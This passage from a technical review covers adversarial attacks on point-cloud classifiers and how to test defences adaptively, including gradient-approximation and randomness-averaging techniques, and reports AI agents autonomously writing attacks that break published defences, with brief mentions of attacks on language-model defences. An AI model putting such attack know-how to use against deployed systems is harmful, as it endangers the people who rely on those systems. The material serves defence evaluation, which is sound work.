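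Public leaderboards for image classifiers have excluded defences with random or non-differentiable steps because such defences are hard to evaluate. The same rule would exclude most of the filters and purifiers proposed for point clouds.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | What the defence assumed | What got past it | Did the attacker's cost rise? | Has the race stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
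| Outlier filters (SOR) | Attacks leave stray points | The kNN attack and JGBA | Slightly | No |
| DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++ | Attackers can't follow gradients through the defence | Attacks on the whole system | DUP-Net doubled the $L_2$ change for one attack; unknown for GvG-PointNet++ | No |
| Adversarial training | A short gradient search finds nearly the worst change | Black-box attacks on DGCNN and PCT | Yes on PointNet, little on the other two | No, but PointNet kept part of its gain |
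| Surface restoration (IF-Defense, PointDP) | A model of clean shapes will undo the attack | JGBA on IF-Defense; attacks on PointDP's latent code in one study | Little for IF-Defense; more computation for PointDP | No for IF-Defense, unsettled for PointDP |
| Purifiers of 2026 (PWAVEP, APC) | Changes are high-frequency, or resemble those in training | No reported attack has targeted the whole system | Unknown | Too early to say |
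| Certified voting (PointGuard, PointCert) | The attacker alters a limited number of points | Nothing within the limit; moving every point goes beyond it | Yes, the attacker must alter more points | Yes, within the limit |
| LiDAR checks (CARLO, Shadow-Catcher) | A spoofer can inject about 200 points | Equipment that injects over 6,000 on an older sensor | Yes, in hardware and aiming | No |

The assumptions differ in how easily an attacker can make them false. Stray points and high frequencies are features of particular attacks, and an attacker can avoid producing them by adding one term to the objective. The belief that nobody could attack through SOR lasted about two years, and the 200-point limit on LiDAR spoofing lasted about three, until better equipment allowed attackers to exceed it.

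With certified voting, publishing the defence first does not put the defender at a disadvantage, because the proof already covers every attack within the limit. However, the guarantee is narrow, and the method requires many passes through the classifier.

Adversarial training on PointNet has the best result among the defences without a proof of robustness. The trained network kept about 40% accuracy under the strongest attack reported against it. Later attacks may lower that figure further, but attackers have at least tried to defeat the network itself.

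### Three objections

Few real attackers have a model's parameters, and attacks computed on another network often fail, so a white-box result can overstate the danger to a particular system. But attackers can know how a defence works without having the parameters. For example, anyone can read that SOR usually uses $k=2$ and $\alpha=1.1$. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns language models, predicts that attackers who know about a deployed defence will optimise against it.

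The cycle also occurs when attackers see only a model's output scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) found that the leading defence against such attacks on image classifiers was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and proposed a replacement. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports that a newer defence held up against two adaptive attacks, one of them from the same year. That is encouraging, but the defence's accuracy under two attacks is only an upper bound on its robustness.

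Most practical security works by making attacks harder, and some defences do this. How much it helps depends on whether every attacker faces the difficulty each time. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks bypassed many image defences, while complex or randomised ones held up relatively well. Someone spoofing a LiDAR needs equipment near the road for every attack, but researchers had to work out how to get past SOR only once, and other attackers can reuse their public code.

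Extra computation does little to stop an attacker who needs to fool the network on only one object. If one pass through a randomised purifier took 0.1 seconds, an attack that averaged over 100 passes at each of 200 steps would take about half an hour. Skilled labour is also getting cheaper, because AI agents can do some of it. In early 2025, the best agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 21% of real image defences without human help, and agents have improved greatly since.

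**The cycle has produced progress.** Researchers have learned something from each round, and attackers now have to work within much tighter limits than in 2018. Rising accuracy scores, the usual evidence of progress, are less convincing. In *APC*'s tests on PointNet, average accuracy rises with each newer purifier, from DUP-Net to IF-Defense to APC. But stronger attacks had already defeated the first two, and nobody has reported an adaptive attack on APC.

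*Position*, a paper mainly about language models, separates progress against typical attacks from progress against the worst case. It describes robustness to small changes as "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. For point clouds, the static averages are evidence of progress against the attacks in the benchmark. Progress against the worst case is clearest for adversarially trained PointNet and for the certified schemes, which provide guarantees that were unavailable before 2021.

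## How to test a defence against an adversary who knows it

Most of the advice on testing defences comes from work on images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist, and a year later Tramèr and colleagues drew general lessons from the thirteen defences they had circumvented. Nearly all of this applies to point clouds, though testers must also account for attackers who add or delete points. The checklist comes with a warning against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest known defences do not pass them all.

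### Stating the threat model

A threat model should define the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities precisely enough for someone to prove the claim of robustness wrong. Defence papers should normally count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, because a network that resists attacks aimed at any wrong label also resists attacks aimed at a particular one.

The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random noise generated afresh for each cloud meets both conditions. The settings of an outlier filter probably don't, because an attacker can try the few plausible values. Static tests assume an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and Carlini and colleagues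 see no justification for studying such an attacker.

For point clouds, the attacker's abilities include how far points may move and how many the attacker may add or drop. How much change a distance limit allows also depends on the distance formula and the scale of the objects. Most researchers scale each object to fit a sphere of radius 1, but Sun and colleagues used a cube with sides of length 2 in their PointDP tests. An object that reaches the cube's corners is about 1.7 times as large as it would be in the sphere, so a limit of 0.05 per coordinate allows a smaller change relative to its size.

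An attack counts as a break only if it stays within the limits in the defence's original claim. An attack that uses a larger change or a different kind of change may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute that claim.

### Building the attack

The first attack to try is plain PGD through the whole pipeline, from raw points to class scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original defence papers. They added complications only when something simpler had failed, partly because it is easier to see why a simple attack isn't working.

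Testers should first check that the attack works with the defence switched off, especially for DGCNN and PCT, whose neighbour searches interrupt the gradient even without a defence. If a step in the defence has no useful derivative, the attacker can then use BPDA, which replaces that step with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass.

One of the thirteen defences deliberately interrupted the gradient. It kept only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input could switch many outputs on or off. Tramèr and colleagues list it among the defences for which the method used to find adversarial inputs mattered. A neighbour search makes a similar selection when it keeps only the $k$ nearest points, so gradient descent alone is probably not enough to test networks that use one.

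The attack's objective has to match the defence. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. Many of the evaluations they examined used losses for which even a perfect optimiser might not have found a misclassified input. The attacks on the latent codes of IF-Defense and PointDP have this flaw, because a chair's code can change a lot and still describe a chair.

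A feature adversary, which Tramèr and colleagues found effective against many detectors, gives the search a destination. The attacker picks a clean cloud $X^*$ from another class and looks for an allowed change that minimises

$$\|e(X') - e(X^*)\|^2$$

where $e$ is the encoder. If $X^*$ is a sofa, progress on this objective makes the purifier more likely to restore the attacked chair as a sofa. Against PointDP, the attacker should probably add the classifier's loss as well, because the denoiser also receives a noisy copy of the attacked cloud.

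### Averaging over randomness

If a defence uses random noise $r$, its gradient changes from run to run. The usual remedy, called expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over $n$ independent runs:

$$\nabla_X\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(F_r(X), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_X L(F_{r_i}(X), y)$$

Suppose the true gradient for one coordinate is 0.2 and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 1. One run gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the correct sign about 98% of the time.

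Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random numbers in the defence and attacking that single version. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the reason, and the attack probably contains a mistake. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate falls.

### Combining shifting, adding and dropping

The guidelines for images have no direct equivalent of this step. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists poor transfer between threat models among the main limitations of adversarial training. A PointNet trained on shifted points remained vulnerable to dropped points.

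A real attacker could drop, add and shift points in the same cloud, so testing each kind of edit separately is only a start. Suppose the threat model allows 50 dropped points, 50 added points and a shift of 0.05 per coordinate. A simple combined attack could delete the points with the highest saliency, start the new points on top of critical ones, and then run PGD on the resulting cloud. Every few steps, it could recompute which points to delete.

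The attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget, so a good combined attack should lower accuracy at least as much as any of its three parts does alone. If it doesn't, the search needs to be improved.

### AutoAttack

Testers who don't want to tune every attack by hand often use AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced for images. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, including two versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. At set checkpoints, these two either keep the step size or halve it, and after halving it they restart from the best point so far, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains.

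The two versions use different losses. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when the network is very confident. The second uses a ratio of raw scores:

$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

Here $Z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 2, the ratio is −0.75. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the ratio, so a defence can't weaken this loss just by inflating its scores.

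The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks helps because a network may resist one completely but be vulnerable to another, and because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different inputs.

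AutoAttack is not adaptive. Three of its attacks differentiate whatever system the tester gives them, so they need a usable gradient. The fourth, the black-box Square Attack, changes square blocks of pixels, so it would need a redesign for point clouds, which have no pixels. In their PointDP paper, Sun and colleagues describe their AutoAttack as just the self-adjusting PGD. This may explain why it missed so many of the adversarial examples that the black-box Nattack found on adversarially trained DGCNN. A full ensemble with a working black-box attack might have exposed the problem without Nattack.

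*Less is more*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, found that shorter sequences of AutoAttack's components often match the full version on four robust image models, with much less computation. Averaging over randomness usually brought only modest gains. That may not hold for a purifier such as PointDP, which adds fresh noise on every run.

### Black-box and transfer attacks

Black-box attacks can reveal gradient masking because they don't need gradients. Some, such as SPSA, use the class scores, while others, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the final label. Label-only attacks are slower, but a defence is less likely to block them by accident.

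Black-box attacks on images can need more than 100,000 queries, far more than the 2,000 per object used in the DeepSym tests. Carlini and colleagues also reported in 2019 that the best black-box attacks did poorly against randomised defences, so the fact that SPSA and Nattack failed to break PointDP is only weak evidence that it is robust.

A transfer attack computes the adversarial cloud on a similar network and then feeds it to the defended system. The undefended classifier is a good network to use, and the attack should continue until that classifier is highly confident in the wrong label. Static attacks are transfer attacks of this kind, and they are still a useful check because an adaptive attack that does worse than a static one isn't working properly.

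Running many similar attacks adds little. IFGM and PGD are both iterated gradient attacks, and in the *APC* comparison on PointNet their results differ by at most 1.2 percentage points for every defence. Including both mainly gives this type of attack twice the weight in the average.

### Warning signs

Several simple checks can show that an attack is too weak, even if nobody knows how to improve it. Point-cloud defences have failed each check in this table.

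| Check | Expected result | Point-cloud case that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the budget | Accuracy falls to zero | GvG-PointNet++ kept 15.4% under an $L_2$ budget of over half the object's radius per point |
| Compare white-box and black-box attacks | White-box attacks do at least as well | Adversarially trained DGCNN kept 67.4% under PGD and 5.4% under Nattack |
| Compare adaptive and static attacks | Adaptive attacks do at least as well | PointDP with CurveNet kept 87.7% under PGD on the latent code and 71.7% under static PGD |
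| Add more steps | Accuracy levels off | Median pooling was still losing accuracy after 1,000 steps |
| Compare scores with and without an attack | At least a few predictions change | The lattice classifier scored 89.51% both ways |

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the attacker's budget, here the most that each coordinate may change, until accuracy reaches zero. If objects fit in a sphere of radius 1, an attacker with a budget of 1 can move every point to the centre. All objects then become the same cloud, and a system without randomness must give them all the same label. With a budget of 2, the attacker can turn any object into any other with the same number of points. If accuracy stays well above zero at that budget, the attack has failed, whatever the defence.

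The tester can check that an attack runs for enough steps by doubling the number and seeing whether more attacks succeed. White-box attacks on images usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, but the attack on one defence took a million. A threat model that allows an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000 is unrealistic.

Restarts matter because one run of an attack can miss an adversarial example that another would find. If a search from a random starting point succeeds on a given cloud 10% of the time, a tester who starts only once will usually record that cloud as robust. Ten independent starts will find an adversarial example about 65% of the time, and fifty will find one more than 99% of the time.

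### Worst cases, combined attacks and small samples

A defence's average can be far above its lowest score, as these PointNet results from the *APC* comparison show.

| Defence | Average of 11 attacks | Lowest accuracy | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOR | 65.8% | 16.7% | HiT-ADV |
| DUP-Net | 72.3% | 31.1% | HiT-ADV |
| CausalPC | 74.8% | 38.3% | HiT-ADV |
| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 51.6% | HiT-ADV |
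| Hybrid training | 80.1% | 62.5% | HiT-ADV |
| IF-Defense | 80.6% | 58.3% | Dropping points |
| APC | 84.7% | 79.4% | Dropping points |

IF-Defense averages 80.6% accuracy across eleven attacks, but its accuracy falls to 58.3% when the attacker drops points. That weakness is mostly hidden in the average because accuracy under the other ten attacks averages 82.8%. Hybrid training ranks slightly below IF-Defense by average accuracy but above it by minimum accuracy.

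Dropping points was the least effective of the eleven attacks on undefended PointNet, where it left 36.1% accuracy, but the most effective on IF-Defense. A tester who kept only the attacks that worked best on the undefended network would have missed it. These attacks were all static, meaning they were not adapted to the defence, so even the lowest accuracy figures may be far too high for an adversary who knows the defence.

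An attacker can also choose a different attack for each cloud. Suppose one attack leaves 80% accuracy and another leaves 75%, so the first fools the system on 20 of every 100 clouds and the second on 25. If the 20 are all among the 25, an attacker with both attacks still fools the system on only 25, and accuracy stays at 75%. If the two groups don't overlap, the attacker fools it on 45, and accuracy falls to 55%. Narrowing that range requires a record of which attacks succeed on each cloud.

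The same reasoning applies to the eleven attacks on IF-Defense, which has 84.8% accuracy on clean clouds. If clouds that it misclassifies without an attack stay misclassified under attack, its accuracy against all eleven attacks combined could be anywhere from about 38% to 58.3%. Carlini and colleagues note that the most effective single attack often gives nearly the same result as choosing the best attack for each input, so the true figure may be close to 58.3%. They still recommend reporting the result for each input.

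Sampling error is a further problem. If a defence classifies 75% of $n$ attacked clouds correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{n}}$$

For the 128 clouds in PointDP's adaptive tests, the margin of error is 7.5 percentage points, so a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy under that attack of 67.5% to 82.5%. With all 2,468 test clouds, the margin would be 1.7 points. A margin of two points requires about 1,800 clouds. A larger sample makes the score more precise but doesn't make the attack stronger.

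When testers run two attacks on the same clouds, they can learn more by comparing the results cloud by cloud than by comparing averages. On DGCNN with PointDP, Nattack fooled about six more clouds out of 128 than PGD through the denoiser did. If Nattack fooled six clouds that PGD missed and PGD fooled none that Nattack missed, a split that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If the split was sixteen to ten, it could easily be due to chance. The published averages are consistent with either split.

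The tester can also compare the attacks on individual clouds. If Nattack fools the network on a cloud and PGD doesn't, PGD has failed to find an adversarial example. If the defence is randomised, the tester should classify Nattack's adversarial cloud several times to check that the wrong label wasn't due to chance.

### When an adaptive attack fails

A successful attack shows that a defence can be beaten, since anyone can check that the altered cloud is within the limits and gets the wrong label. If a careful adaptive attack fails, however, the defence may be robust or the attacker may have missed something. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks very often fail only because the person running them made a correctable mistake. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, add that many tests use unverified attack code or give different attacks unequal amounts of computation.

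A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence is robust if the same attacker rarely fails against defences that don't work. Suppose, for illustration, that one new defence in ten is robust. A failed attack raises the chance that the defence is robust from 10% to only 18% if the attacker fails against half of the defences that don't work, but to 69% if the attacker fails against one in twenty of them.

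Testers can estimate how often an attack misses a weakness by running it on defences with known weaknesses. An attack meant for a new purifier should first reduce DUP-Net's accuracy to nearly zero, as earlier adaptive attacks did. Carlini and colleagues also suggest building a deliberately flawed model to see whether the attack finds the flaw. Testers can also remove the components that are supposed to provide the security. If the network still looks robust, something else is blocking the attack.

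Testing cannot rule out an attack that nobody has thought of. Only a certificate can, within its limits. Independent testing helps, but in 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Designers can make independent testing easier by publishing the trained model and a simple command that runs the whole defence. When Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing their security.

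Published code also helps settle disputes. Tramèr and colleagues offered their attack code or adversarial examples to the designers of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

Later papers should then use the corrected results. If a defence first scored 99% and a stronger attack cut its score to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say that comparisons should use 80%. By that rule, the DUP-Net row in the table above should also give DUP-Net's result against an adaptive attack.

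### AI agents as attackers

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can write these attacks. It includes 51 implementations of image defences from real research code, plus 24 rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on the clean images.

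In early 2025, general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that worked through the task in four steps. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that did best on real code.

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a usable form | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find a working single-step attack | 13 |
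| Extend it to a multi-step attack | 11 |

The agent never got a usable gradient for 29 of the defences. It failed to run 20 of them in a usable form, often because it couldn't convert complicated code. Nearly all of the other nine contained a step with no straightforward differentiable version. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. The models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

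Other failures concerned the attack itself. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that summed the input pixels. When a misleading gradient made the multi-step attack fail, the agent never found the right fix. Giving a model the published attack on a defence didn't significantly improve its results.

Later agents did better, with Claude Opus 4 breaking 30% of the real defences by July 2025 and Carlini and colleagues' best ensemble of agents breaking 37%, along with 87% of the teaching versions. These latest published scores predate a large improvement in AI agents, so they are best treated as a minimum for what agents can do in late 2026. Agents can therefore write some adaptive attacks without human help, but the benchmark covers only images, so it doesn't measure how well they would do on point clouds.

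Research in 2025 found the same pattern in language-model defences, which developers usually test against fixed attacks or weak searches. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents developed new attack algorithms against language models, argues that any new defence should at least survive such automated attacks.

That requirement would be cheap to meet. In the early 2025 tests, an attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. Before publication, a designer could give an agent the released code for a point-cloud purifier and ask it to attack the whole pipeline. A successful attack would reveal a weakness early. To interpret a failure, the designer would need to know how often the same agent breaks point-cloud defences with known weaknesses, and the benchmark's image results don't measure that.
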